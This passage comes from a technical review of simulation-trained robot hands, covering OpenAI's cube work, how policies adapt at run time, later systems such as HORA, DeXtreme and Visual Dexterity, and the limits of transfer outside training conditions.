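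The last objection concerned how far the skill extends beyond the cube. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, Andrychowicz argued that few rigid objects are more complicated than a Rubik's Cube and that the same approach would lead to widespread use of robots. Dmitry Berenson, who had also commented on the block result, agreed that turning the parts of a cube was much harder than turning a block. But he regarded the two projects as isolated tasks that had each needed a huge amount of engineering. The paper supports his description. OpenAI trained a separate policy for each object, and for the cube it also had to build a new simulated model, a new vision network and a set of prototype cubes.

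## Does the policy adapt to its hand and object while it runs?

A policy can cope with the differences between the simulated hands and the real one in two ways. It can use one cautious strategy across its whole training range, like the firm grip in the earlier friction example. Or, while it runs, it can infer how the current hand and block behave and adjust to them. OpenAI believed that its policies adapted in this second way.

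### How a network with fixed weights can adapt

Training ends before the policy runs on the robot, so its weights no longer change. Its memory does. At each step, the recurrent part of the network computes

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t)

where o_t is the latest set of sensor readings, h_{t−1} is the memory left from the previous step, and f is the same function throughout. The policy's commands depend on h_t, and so on everything that has happened since the trial began. Suppose the policy tells a finger to bend 10 degrees further and the finger moves only 6. A network with memory can take this into account and ask for more next time. A network without memory will respond to the same readings in the same way, however often that has failed.

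Akkaya and colleagues called this "emergent meta-learning". Meta-learning generally means learning how to learn, but they meant more narrowly that during a trial the policy improves its estimate of how the hand and object respond to commands. Engineers call this online system identification. It is "emergent" because the policy isn't explicitly rewarded for it. The team hypothesised that a network of limited size can't memorise a separate solution for every simulator if there are enough of them, so it learns a general way of adjusting. This hypothesis was also their main reason for developing ADR.

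### What memory is worth in theory

Two simulators might look identical, but in one the block turns only if a finger pushes it to the left, and in the other only if the finger pushes it to the right. To avoid failing completely in one of them, a policy without memory has to choose a direction at random, so on average half its pushes fail, however long the trial lasts. A policy with memory can switch direction if its first push fails and then keep pushing the way that works, so at most one push fails.

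Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. With M randomised simulators and an episode of H steps, the gap between the best policy with memory and the best possible policy for the real robot is at most on the order of

D √(M³ H log(MH))

in total reward, where D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The total loss grows only slightly faster than the square root of the episode's length, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. Without memory, the loss per step may never shrink, as in the example. (The tighter limit mentioned earlier, which hardly depends on H, holds only if the simulators are easy to tell apart.)

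The proof for that easier case starts with a simple policy that tries commands whose results differ between simulators, rules out the simulators that don't fit, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. Suppose this policy's loss, meaning how far its reward falls below the best possible, is at most C in every simulator. Training on all M simulators finds the policy with the highest average reward, so the trained policy's average loss is also at most C. No loss can be negative, so the trained policy's loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches the real robot, is at most M × C.

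The assumption behind D fits robot hands badly, because no sequence of commands will bring back a block the hand has dropped. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H even for a policy with memory. Loosening the grip to test how slippery the block is may cause a drop and end the trial.

Domain randomisation usually draws from continuous ranges, which contain infinitely many simulators. For that case, Chen and colleagues also assume that simulators close to the real robot give similar rewards. That assumption is also doubtful for a hand, because a small change in friction can decide whether the block slips. The theory is a good reason to expect memory to help, but it can't be used to predict how much memory helps a hand turning a block.

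### Removing the memory

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this on the real hand in 2018. They trained three versions of the block system with all randomisations and ran each ten times with markers on the block.

| Policy network | Value network | Median | Mean | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | With memory | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| Without memory | With memory | 3.5 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Without memory | Without memory | 3 | 4.6 | 15 |

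The policy with memory averaged about 14 more goals than either policy without it, with a standard error of about 5.6. Those policies often got stuck and ran out of time, as one would expect if they kept repeating a push that didn't work.

However, OpenAI tested the three versions at different times. The 2019 rerun of the 2018 policy showed that changes to the hand can reduce the number of goals reached by about as much as the difference attributed here to memory. The hand probably changed less during the 2018 tests, but nobody measured this. The rerun also shows a limit to adaptation, because this policy had a memory and still could not adjust to the modified hand.

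Memory can also help a policy without identifying the physics. This policy received positions but no speeds, and memory would let it estimate speeds from successive positions. Memory could also help it compensate for noisy readings and markers that sometimes froze. The missing speeds alone can't explain the benefit, because Andrychowicz and colleagues found that without any randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well in simulation. But the randomised simulator combined varied physics with noise and frozen markers, so we can't tell from the robot test whether memory helped the policy adapt to the hand or filter bad readings.

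### Disturbing the policy in simulation

Akkaya and colleagues looked for adaptation more directly in the Rubik's Cube policy. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, they had the hand attempt 50 flips of the cube and disturbed the system after the 10th and 30th. If the policy was adapting, its flips should get faster at first, slow after each disturbance, and then speed up again.

In undisturbed trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds. Part of this improvement came from the cube's position, because the first flip started from a random position and later flips started from a grip the hand had already arranged.

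Wiping the policy's memory is the cleanest test because it changes neither the physics nor the cube's position. The next flip took longer, and flip times then fell again, so the memory must have contained something that made the hand faster. The slowdown was much smaller than at the start of the trial, and the hand hardly ever failed after a wipe. A good grip on the cube seems to have prevented failures even without the memory.

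In the second test, the team kept the memory but drew new values for all the randomised physics. Flips again slowed and then recovered, but the hand failed more often than after a memory wipe. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. Another possible reason is that many trials with difficult physics have already failed by the tenth flip, so the surviving trials have easier physics than average. Drawing new values brings the difficult cases back, which would raise the failure rate even for a policy that never adapts. The early loss of difficult trials could also explain part of the fall in failures during undisturbed trials. The team avoided this problem in the timing results by including only trials that reached all 50 flips.

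The third test disabled a randomly chosen joint. Failures jumped and then gradually declined. In separate trials with a joint disabled from the start, the hand improved over all 50 flips but never performed as well as an intact hand. When the joint failed partway through, the policy did not quite reach the performance it achieved in those trials. What it had learned about an intact hand may have kept it from adapting fully, or it may have had less time to adjust.

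These tests are good evidence that the policy adapts in simulation. For the real hand, OpenAI has only informal observations. The team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several flips and rotations each time, but the team didn't measure how much worse it performed, and a cautious policy that never adapts might also have managed this.

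The scores published by Akkaya and colleagues don't support their impression that the real hand dropped the cube more often early in a trial, before the policy had learned how the cube behaved. With the best policy and the sensor-equipped cube, two or three of the ten trials would have ended within the first ten subgoals if the failure rate had been constant, but only one did.

### Reading the network's memory

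If the policy identifies the physical properties of its hand and object, its memory should contain information about them. In 2018 Andrychowicz and colleagues found that after five seconds of simulated handling, they could use the network's memory to tell in 80 per cent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

Akkaya and colleagues repeated this with more properties. They ran the policies in many simulators, recorded the policies' memory at set times, and trained a second, small network to predict from it whether a property was above or below average. Its accuracy was close to chance (50 per cent) at the start of a trial. Accuracy soon rose above 80 per cent for the size of the object, but stayed between 50 and 60 per cent for the mass of the Rubik's Cube.

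The difference may reflect what each task needs. The block policy's memory contained more information about mass than the cube policy's, and Akkaya and colleagues point out that the block policy tosses the block around, while the cube policy turns the cube more deliberately. The cube's mass varied from 36 to 158 grams in these tests. If the cube policy could not tell a light cube from a heavy one, it must have handled both in much the same way. It could then adapt to size while using the same cautious approach for every mass. But low accuracy doesn't prove that the memory lacked information about mass, since a larger second network might have found it.

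The team also divided the range of sizes into eight equal parts and had the second network estimate the probability of each. The uncertainty started at 3 bits, meaning all eight were equally likely, and fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds, which is roughly like narrowing eight possibilities down to four. It then levelled off, which Akkaya and colleagues took as a sign that the policy stores only what it needs. However, they had trained the second network only on memories recorded at 4.8 seconds, so it may have been less able to read later ones.

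Policies with more varied training held more information in their memory. For the block policies, predictions of the block's size from the memory after 4.8 seconds were 68 per cent accurate for the small ADR policy, 75 for the medium, 79 for the large and 83 for the XL. As in the comparison on the robot, the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

The size of a block is fairly easy to infer from the distance between the fingertips gripping it, so some of what the second network found may have reflected only the latest readings. A network can also hold information without using it. OpenAI could have tested whether the policy uses its estimate by altering the memory to indicate a larger cube and checking whether the fingers opened wider, but it reported no such test.

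### Estimating the object explicitly

Another approach is to build the estimate into the system. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, did this for an Allegro Hand in a system known as HORA. The hand holds an object with its fingertips, without support from the palm, and keeps turning it about a vertical axis. It has no cameras or touch sensors and relies on proprioception alone. Training takes place in simulation, in two stages:

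1. The policy receives privileged information about the object: its position, size, mass, friction and centre of mass, nine numbers in all. An encoder, a small network trained together with the policy, compresses them into eight numbers, z_t. The policy uses these with the joint angles and commands from the last three steps.
2. The policy's weights are frozen. A third network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z_t from the joint angles and commands of the last 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. Training reduces the squared difference between its estimate and the true z_t.

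On the robot, the adaptation module replaces the encoder and keeps updating its estimate. Joint angles can provide some information about the object because a finger that stops short of its commanded angle is probably pressing against something, and how far short it stops depends on the resistance.

Qi and colleagues trained HORA only on cylinders, with masses from 10 to 250 grams and friction coefficients from 0.3 to 3. Training took about 7,000 hours of simulated experience, less than a hundredth of what OpenAI's block policy needed, though HORA's task was easier. They then compared HORA with three alternatives on the real hand, using six heavy objects, six irregular ones and 20 starting grasps, with a limit of 30 seconds.

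| Policy | Rotation, heavy objects | Time before a fall, heavy objects | Rotation, irregular objects | Time before a fall, irregular objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate (domain randomisation only) | 9.7 radians | 21.6 s | 6.6 radians | 19.8 s |
| Estimate of the nine exact values | 10.4 radians | 18.3 s | 8.2 radians | 13.8 s |
| Estimate of z_t frozen after the first step | not measured | 10.5 s | not measured | 3.6 s |
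| HORA | 24.0 radians | 29.4 s | 19.2 radians | 23.4 s |

The policy without an estimate was slow and cautious, as expected from a single strategy for all objects. HORA turned the objects more than twice as far and held them longer. Estimating the exact values worked less well than estimating z_t, probably because the policy doesn't need them all precisely and some are hard to infer from joint angles.

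Two of these comparisons are less informative than they seem. The frozen estimate came from the first step, when the hand had hardly moved, so its failure doesn't prove that the estimate needs constant updating. A fairer test would have frozen it after a couple of seconds. The policy without an estimate was given only the last three steps. Qi and colleagues tried giving it up to 30 steps in simulation, with and without a recurrent network, but it did worse. OpenAI had found that memory helped, perhaps because OpenAI trained its policy for much longer. HORA's main advantage may therefore be that its adaptation is much easier to train, since the adaptation module has a correct answer to learn from at every step.

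The clearest evidence of adaptation on a real hand comes from a single continuous run in which the team swapped the object every 30 seconds, though the object had never changed during a training episode. The policy takes eight estimated numbers as a direct input, unlike the information in OpenAI's recurrent networks. One of these numbers changed with the diameter of the object in the hand, and another changed with its mass. The hand also used less torque on lighter objects.

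In tests of 33 objects, HORA turned 22 with almost perfect stability, including one as top-heavy as a plastic bottle. Cubes, small objects and some heavy fruit stayed in the hand for only about 10 to 20 seconds. Most failures happened because the fingers touched the object in the wrong place, which the policy could not detect.

### When joint angles are not enough

*PTLD* (Chen, Mukadam and colleagues, 2026) examined this weakness on a real Allegro Hand, comparing HORA's method with one that estimates the object's state from 368 touch sensors. When an object slips, the fingers carry on as before, so the joint angles barely reveal it. The team tried to use each kind of estimate to reconstruct how far the object had recently turned. The average error was 0.95 radians (54 degrees) with joint angles alone and 0.26 radians (15 degrees) with touch as well.

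Touch improved performance on the rotation task by a reported 182 per cent over policies that used only joint angles. With a cube, the policies without touch failed almost immediately. In one run, someone pushed a cylinder upwards. The hand loosened its grip to let the cylinder settle, later pushed it back up when it sank, and kept turning it for more than 220 seconds.

Unlike HORA, the touch policy also learned from recordings on the real hand. To check whether this explained the improvement, Chen, Mukadam and colleagues trained another policy on real recordings with joint angles only, and it also did worse than the one with touch. The benefit of touch is less certain when the hand has to turn an object to requested orientations. Over ten trials each, the hand averaged 3.3 goals with touch and 2.1 without. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors.

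*Tactile Beyond Pixels* (2025) likewise uses touch to correct HORA's estimate on the real hand. *TactileLab* (2026) adds touch to the history that the adaptation module uses, but trains the module in simulation. *TMA* (2026) applies the method to a humanoid robot that turns knobs and pushes panels, using a two-second history.

The method also works without touch when the hand is tilted. In *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it on an Allegro Hand at four palm angles, including upside down, without telling the policy the angle. But they were testing a new reward and new fingertip shapes, and every policy they compared had an adaptation module, so the results don't show how much adaptation contributed.

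*DexFormer* continues OpenAI's implicit approach. It has no adaptation module and instead trains one policy to infer from recent history which of many hands it is controlling. None of these tests runs long enough to show whether a policy can adapt to gradual wear. Pei, whose survey runs to November 2026, still lists long-term reliability among the areas with limited evidence.

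## What have other laboratories shown with simulation-trained hands since 2019?

OpenAI's results were hard to repeat because they depended on an expensive hand, a cage of tracking cameras and a large computing cluster. Other laboratories have since done without this equipment. They have also trained hands in simulation to turn unfamiliar shapes, use tools and pick up hundreds of different objects.

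### Thousands of hands on one GPU

The cluster became unnecessary when simulators moved to the GPU. OpenAI had simulated its hands on CPUs and trained the policy on separate GPUs. NVIDIA's simulator, Isaac Gym, computes the physics on the GPU too. It stores the states of thousands of simulated hands in large arrays and updates them together at each time step. The policy reads its inputs from the same memory, so the data don't have to move between machines.

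Handa and colleagues at NVIDIA used this simulator to build DeXtreme, a cube-turning system, running 16,384 simulated hands on each of eight GPUs. With manually chosen ranges, the GPUs together computed about 700,000 frames a second. At 60 frames per simulated second, that is about 11,700 times faster than real time, in line with the figure of more than 10,000 in NVIDIA's *Reinforcing the value of simulation by teaching dexterity to a real robot*. OpenAI's 2018 cluster was about one and a half times as fast, but it needed thousands of processor cores as well as eight GPUs.

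Handa and colleagues estimated what each training run would have cost at Amazon's cloud prices in October 2022.

| Training run | Hardware | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2018, manual ranges | 6,144 cores, 8 GPUs | 50 hours | $14,280 |
| OpenAI 2019, large ADR policy | 12,800 cores, 32 GPUs | 14 days | $215,685 |
| DeXtreme, manual ranges | 8 GPUs | 34 hours | $554 |
| DeXtreme, ADR | 8 GPUs | 60 hours | $977 |

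With manually set randomization ranges, DeXtreme's training run cost an estimated one twenty-sixth as much as OpenAI's 2018 run. CPU cores account for about nine-tenths of the 2018 estimate, and simulating on the GPU removes nearly all of that expense. The estimates cover one successful training run of the policy and exclude the vision networks and failed runs.

The GPU simulator was less flexible in some respects. It could not give each hand its own gravity, so all the hands shared a value that changed every 720 steps. It also could not change an object's size or mass during a run, so ADR could not widen those two ranges. Using thousands of separate random networks to disturb the policy would have wasted memory, so Handa and colleagues used a single network and switched off a different random part of it for each hand.

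### DeXtreme: a cube in an open laboratory

DeXtreme is the closest repetition of OpenAI's block task. It used the Allegro Hand, which costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand and has one finger fewer. The hand's wrist was locked, and it stood in an open laboratory with three ordinary colour cameras. The goals were more varied than OpenAI's, which always had one face of the block pointing straight up. Some of DeXtreme's goals required its 6.5-centimetre cube to balance on an edge or a corner.

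The system locates the cube in three steps:

1. A neural network finds the cube in each camera's image and marks its eight corners.
2. A program computes the cube's position and orientation from each camera separately, and discards any camera whose corners don't fit the result.
3. It combines the corners from the remaining cameras into points in space and fits a model of the cube to them.

Handa and colleagues could move their cameras, whereas OpenAI's vision network was limited to one camera arrangement because it predicted position and orientation directly from images. They trained their network on five million synthetic images. When it struggled with certain grips on the real hand, they recreated those grips in the simulator and rendered more images of them. The average orientation error in simulation was 5.3 degrees. The error on the real hand is unknown because, without markers, there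 was nothing to check the network's estimates against.

Sometimes the fingers hid so much of the cube that the estimate jumped to a wrong position. To prepare the policy for this, the team replaced the cube's reported position and orientation with random ones in up to 30 per cent of training steps. In the team's log, the best run on the real hand rose from 10 successes in March 2022 to 43 in July, when they added these false readings and the random network. It reached 70 with ADR in August and 112 ten days later with deeper networks. The log records only the best runs, and the team changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much each addition helped.

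Handa and colleagues' best policy averaged 25.1 consecutive successes over 30 trials, compared with 15.2 over ten trials for OpenAI's camera version. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors, although the team says that its policies significantly outperform OpenAI's. The result is still impressive for a cheaper hand with no fingertip markers and, for most of the trials, a loose wire in the thumb.

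In both projects, a goal counted as reached even if the cube was only passing through the 23-degree tolerance. Handa and colleagues therefore ran another 30 trials in which the cube had to stay within that tolerance for ten control steps, or a third of a second. The average fell, but the policy still reached about 19 goals per trial without having been trained to hold the cube still, so most of its successes were evidently not due to the cube passing through the tolerance by chance.

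The ADR policy still performed better in simulation, where it averaged 38.4 successes, than on the real hand. Cables between the finger joints broke or burned, once with smoke coming out of the hand, and the hand had to be left idle for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials.

Low-cost simulation has since let several groups try the cube task on other inexpensive hands, but good results still take a lot of work. *ISyHand* (2025) applied DeXtreme's training method to a hand with a jointed palm, which sometimes caught the cube at its outer edge and rolled it back to the middle. In *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), the cube could get wedged between the fingers and palm of a LEAP Hand, which stalled the policy. A LEAP Hand in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) averaged only 2.0 successes over ten trials, even though its cube carried tags for the cameras and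 the team had calibrated the simulator.

### Visual Dexterity: unfamiliar shapes, held from above

When a hand faces upwards, the palm catches the object if a finger slips, but the hand is in the wrong position for most tools. In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) turned the hand to face downwards. They used the D'Claw, an open-source hand with three fingers, and added a fourth for some tests. The whole set-up cost less than $5,000. They also wanted a single policy for many shapes, including shapes not used in training.

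Training took place in two parts, as in HORA. PPO first trained a "teacher" policy on 150 simulated objects, using privileged information such as the object's exact orientation and speed. The teacher then trained a "student" that received only what the real robot can measure, which is its joint angles and the image from one depth camera, showing the distance to each visible point. While the student controlled the simulated hand, the teacher supplied the command it would have given in each situation, and the student's network adjusted to match.

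The student policy receives all its input as points in space. Some points come from the depth camera, some mark the surfaces of the fingers, which a program calculates from the joint angles, and others show how the object should look at the end. The policy therefore doesn't need a numerical orientation, which would require someone to decide which side of each object is its front. That choice is arbitrary and can't be made consistently for both a toy truck and a duck.

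Training the student on simulated depth images took more than 20 days because the images were slow to compute. The team therefore trained it first on points taken directly from the surfaces of the simulated objects, including the parts a camera could not see. This stage took less than three days. About one more day of training with realistic, partly hidden views prepared the student for the real camera.

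In the real tests, the hand had to turn an object to a random orientation and stop there by itself. OpenAI's policies never had to stop, and Chen, Tippur and colleagues found stopping harder to learn. They tested 12 printed objects 20 times each, with a table under the hand for support. Each figure is the share of trials that ended within 23 degrees of the goal.

| | Seven shapes from training | Five unseen shapes |
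|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 96% | 85% |
| Real hand, rigid fingertips | 81% | 45% |
| Real hand, soft fingertips | 79% | 55% |

The policy's performance fell by 11 percentage points on unfamiliar shapes in simulation and by 24 on the real hand with soft fingertips. It therefore handled new shapes less well when the physics was also unfamiliar. Soft fingertips seem to have helped with the unseen shapes, although the confidence intervals overlap. They did no serious harm, even though the simulator treated the fingertips as rigid.

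Many of the failures were near misses. With soft fingertips, 86 per cent of the trials with unseen shapes ended within 46 degrees of the target. The researchers suspect that stopping at the wrong time caused more failures than moving the wrong way. One object looked almost the same from opposite sides, and the hand sometimes stopped with it facing the wrong way.

The task was much harder without the table. Only the four-fingered version learned to turn objects in the air, which the team encouraged by penalising contact between the object and the table during training. The hand dropped a truck from the training set in 23 per cent of trials and an unseen duck in 56 per cent. When it kept hold of the duck, it came within 23 degrees of the goal 75 per cent of the time, so about a third of attempts with the duck succeeded. These rates are imprecise because the team collected only 20 trials without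 a drop for each object, which implies roughly 26 attempts with the truck and 45 with the duck.

In simulation the hand dropped the duck only about 20 per cent of the time. The difference could come from inaccuracies in the simulator, or the real duck may have been more slippery than the simulated one. Chen, Tippur and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the drops. At 12 commands a second, the hand may react too late to stop a slip, and it has no sense of touch to detect one.

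The teacher could turn many different objects even though it received no information about their shapes and had no memory to infer them from. Knowing an object's exact shape therefore seems to matter less than one might expect, though it might still improve precision.

### One colour camera in bad light

Depth cameras miss printed patterns, which may be the only way to tell the sides of a symmetrical object apart. In *ViserDex*, Bhardwaj, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2026) used one colour camera mounted at the wrist of an Allegro Hand. They tested it in normal light and in dim light that kept changing colour.

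To make training images, the team used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents each object as a cloud of small coloured blobs. It produces realistic pictures quickly, but the colours include the effects of the original lighting. They therefore changed the colours at random before rendering each picture. Changing a patch of neighbouring blobs imitates a shadow or a stain, and changing all the blobs together imitates a different lamp or camera exposure. The changes to the whole object mattered most. Without them, the share of estimates in bad light that were accurate to within 10 millimetres and 10 degrees fell from 56 to 24 per cent.

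The policy learned from a teacher, as in *Visual Dexterity*. For the cube, the teacher trained in 26 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the student took another 16 hours. Instead of using ADR, Bhardwaj and colleagues made training harder as the policy improved by lengthening delays, shortening the time per goal and increasing the penalties for jerky movement.

The researchers ran five trials on the real hand for each object in each kind of light and counted how many goals the hand reached before dropping the object.

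| Object | Mean, normal light | Mean, bad light |
|---|---|---|
| Globe | 87.6 | 76.2 |
| Cube | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| Printed toy | 28.2 | 12.0 |
| Rubber duck | 24.2 | 9.0 |
| Tablet bottle | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| All five | 37.6 | 25.4 |

The globe raises the averages considerably. Without it, they are 25.1 in normal light and 12.7 in bad light, so bad light about halved the average run with the other four objects. The paper's headline figure of more than 25 successes in bad light depends on the globe, the one object that rolls easily. The individual scores are also rough, because each condition had only five trials. The cube's average of 35.4 is higher than DeXtreme's, but five trials are too few to show that the system is better.

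Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried replacing their own vision network with FoundationPose, a general-purpose object tracker, and the hand then averaged only 0.4 successes. FoundationPose produced about four estimates a second, compared with 18 from the team's network, and often lost track of the object when the fingers hid it. However, the team's network and policy both have to be trained separately for each object. ViserDex needed five sets of networks for five objects, whereas *Visual Dexterity* used one policy for all its shapes.

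### Fingertips, two parts and two hands

The Robot Report's *Sanctuary AI's robotic hand demonstrates zero-shot in-hand manipulation* (2026) describes a video of a hand driven by hydraulic fluid instead of electric motors. The hand turned a lettered cube to ten target orientations in a row using only its fingertips, which had to hold the cube while turning it because there was no palm underneath to catch it. Sanctuary AI, the Canadian company that built the hand, says it trained the policy entirely in simulation. The video shows that the hand can do the task, but the company did not publish the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell how often it fails.

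*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) added a second object. Using one depth camera, a hand put together a bottle, a syringe and a marker pen, adjusting the parts in its grasp and often pushing them together with the little finger. When the team replayed recorded commands without camera feedback, small errors built up until the parts no longer fitted. With feedback, the hand could recover, for example by quickly pushing the plunger back into the syringe after somebody pulled it out.

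Researchers have also trained humanoid robots to use two multi-fingered hands together. Pei describes an approach that automatically adjusts the simulator to match the real robot, uses reward designs that suit several tasks, and trains separate policies for parts of the problem before combining them into one. For two-handed tasks with hinged objects, a virtual controller can help move the object early in training, then gradually stop as the hands take over. This work is at an earlier stage than work on one-handed manipulation. Pei notes that controllers for a humanoid's whole body often treat the hands as simple grippers, and that there are still few good results for mobile robots with two multi-fingered hands.

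### Using tools

To use a hammer, a robot has to pick it up by the handle, turn it in the hand and keep hold of it when it hits something. Engineers normally design a separate simulation and reward for each tool. In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) avoided this by treating every task as moving an object through a series of positions and orientations.

They trained one policy to control an arm and hand with 29 degrees of freedom in all. The simulated tools were simple combinations of a handle and a head, each a box or a cylinder of random size and density, and the goals were random too. Once the hand had grasped the tool, the main part of the reward was

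max(d* − d, 0)

plus a bonus for reaching the goal. Here d is the tool's present distance from the goal and d* is the smallest distance so far. The hand therefore earns something only when it brings the tool closer than ever before. OpenAI's block reward charged the policy for letting the block slip back. This one does not, but the hand also earns nothing for making up the lost ground.

A person gives the real robot a task by performing it once in front of a camera that records colour and depth. Software builds a 3D model of the tool and extracts its movement, which becomes the list of goals. The policy receives the tool's current position and orientation and a rough box around its handle, but not its detailed shape. It needs no further training for a new tool.

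Kedia and colleagues tested a general policy in 120 real trials, covering 24 tasks and 12 tools, from thin markers to heavy hammers. On average, it got 37 per cent further through a task than methods that copied a person's hand movements or kept a fixed grasp. Policies trained for a single tool and task did about equally well, so the general policy's main benefit is that it doesn't have to be retrained for each new tool or task. Five trials per task are too few to show how reliable it is with any one tool.

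The robot tracked its tools with FoundationPose, the program that failed in the ViserDex tests. Here it ran at 30 updates a second and used depth as well as colour. Tools also stick out of the hand, so the fingers probably hide less of a tool than of a cube.

### Grasping works with many more objects

Robots can handle a far greater variety of objects when they only have to pick them up than when they have to reorient them. RobustDexGrasp, a 2025 system, succeeded in 94.6 per cent of tests over 512 real objects, according to Pei. In simulation it reached 97.0 per cent over almost 248,000 objects, so it lost little performance on the real robot. The real reorientation tests by Chen, Tippur and colleagues used five unseen shapes and had a 55 per cent success rate with a supporting table.

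Grasping probably generalises better because it tolerates more error. The fingers can close until they meet the object, and a firm squeeze makes up for some uncertainty about its shape and friction. Reorienting an object takes repeated changes of grip, and each one is another chance to drop it. The two laboratories used different hands and objects, so comparing their results doesn't measure how much harder reorientation is. But a gap of this size, in both the number of objects and the success rate, is unlikely to come from those differences alone.

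Grasping policies have also begun to work outside a fixed laboratory set-up. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COWBOY*, put a LEAP Hand and an arm on a wheeled base and had the robot pick hundreds of objects from shelves, drawers and cluttered tables. A conventional controller brings the hand close to the object without hitting anything, and then one of three learned policies, each for a different kind of grasp, takes over. This division meant that reinforcement learning did not have to learn to handle every room. The team then ran the controller and grasping policies together in thousands of simulated scenes and trained a single policy to imitate them from camera data.

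### Why there is no league table

The table lists the main results on real hands, with OpenAI's camera version for comparison. "In a row" means consecutive successes, and a dash means the cited source gives no figure or description.

| System | Hand | Task | Sensing | Objects | Real trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Shadow, palm up | Turn a block, one face up | Three colour cameras, fingertip markers | 1 | 10 | Mean of 15.2 in a row |
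| Handa and colleagues | Allegro, palm up | Turn a cube to any orientation | Three colour cameras, joint angles | 1 | 30 | Mean of 25.1 in a row |
| Chen, Tippur and colleagues | D'Claw, three soft fingertips, facing down over a table | Turn an object and stop | One depth camera, joint angles | 12, of which 5 unseen | 240 | 79% for known shapes, 55% for unseen |
| Chen, Tippur and colleagues | D'Claw, four fingers, facing down | The same, in the air | One depth camera, joint angles | 2, of which 1 unseen | About 70 | Dropped 23% (truck) and 56% (duck) |
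| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Allegro | Turn an object to any orientation | One colour camera, joint angles | 5, each with its own policy | 25 in each light | Mean of 37.6 in a row, 25.4 in bad light |
| *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* | LEAP | Turn a cube | Tags on the cube | 1 | 10 | Mean of 2.0 in a row |
| Sanctuary AI | Hydraulic, fingertips only | Turn a cube | – | 1 | – | 10 in a row in one video |
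| Kedia and colleagues | Multi-fingered hand on an arm | Use tools | One colour and depth camera, joint angles | 12 | 120 | 37% more progress than simpler methods |
| RobustDexGrasp, from Pei | Multi-fingered | Grasp | – | 512 | – | 94.6% success |

These scores can't be used to rank the systems, because they measure different things. DeXtreme's 30 trials contain 752 successes and 30 failures, or about 96 per cent per goal, while *Visual Dexterity* reports 79 per cent. DeXtreme's hand always held the same cube above an upturned palm, and the cube only had to pass through the goal. The D'Claw hand in *Visual Dexterity* had to recognise the goal, stop there and handle 12 shapes. Chen, Tippur and colleagues write that a strictly fair comparison with earlier work is impossible.

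Even the mean number of successes in a row depends on the rules. OpenAI stopped its trials at 50 successes, while DeXtreme and ViserDex let theirs continue, so a single lucky run can raise their averages a lot. OpenAI and DeXtreme also ended a trial if the hand got stuck, whereas ViserDex defined failure as dropping the object. Pei warns that grasping success rates are also not comparable across papers, and that the field still lacks a shared real-world test with a standard set of objects.

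None of these systems repeats OpenAI's hardest test, in which one hand turned the faces of an ordinary 3×3×3 Rubik's Cube. *FINGR* comes closest, but it uses a 2×2×2 cube and a policy learned from human demonstrations. Somebody may have repeated the full task with less publicity. The better-known projects have moved on to a wider variety of simpler objects, using cheaper hands and fewer sensors.

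## Where does transfer fail outside the training conditions?

A policy trained in simulation can face four kinds of unfamiliar conditions on a real hand. A property that varied in training may fall outside its training range, as when a block is heavier than any in the simulator. The real hand may be subject to a physical effect that the simulator doesn't model. The object or task may be new. The hand may also change after training, through wear, repair or an upgrade. These conditions need different remedies. Training with a wider range of weights can prepare a policy for a heavier block, but it doesn't add a missing effect to the simulator.

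### Values beyond the range

Training with domain randomisation maximises the policy's average reward across the simulated conditions. If an object's mass never occurs in those conditions, training neither rewards nor penalises what the policy does with that object. The policy may still cope, because neural networks tend to respond in similar ways to similar inputs, but training does not ensure it.

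A policy can work slightly outside the conditions it was trained in. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that their block policy performed well even though the camera estimates had larger errors than the noise used in training. But the difference was small. Position errors averaged 9.3 millimetres on the real hand, compared with about 8 in simulation if the training noise of 5 millimetres applied to each coordinate, as is usual. The orientation errors were no larger than the training noise.

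Grasping results have been worse when conditions differed more from training. *D-REX* (2026) presents a system that estimates an object's mass before grasping it, and compares it with CrossDex, an earlier policy trained on masses from 0.5 to 1.5 kilograms. The team made one shape in three masses, all below 0.5 kilograms, and ran ten real grasps per condition. They concluded that randomisation works well within or near the training range but degrades for very light objects. However, the only success rate they give for CrossDex within its training range, 89 per cent, comes from simulation. They report no real test in that range, so some of the loss could come from the ordinary gap between simulation and reality.

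Engineers can vary a simulated property more widely in training if they know that it matters. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) describes training a hand to bring an object to a requested position and orientation. Friction and motor gains vary from half to double their normal values, whereas OpenAI's 2018 training varied friction by 30 per cent either way. The wrist can also point in any direction. But the object's mass stays between 10 and 100 grams and its size within 2.5 per cent of normal, so a 200-gram apple would be well outside the training conditions.

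*Aero Hand Open* states such limits more plainly than most papers. Because of a programming error, the simulated cube always weighed 69.2 grams and had a friction coefficient of 0.3. The paper lists both properties as not randomised, so as not to "claim a robustness we did not train for".

### A prism and a ball

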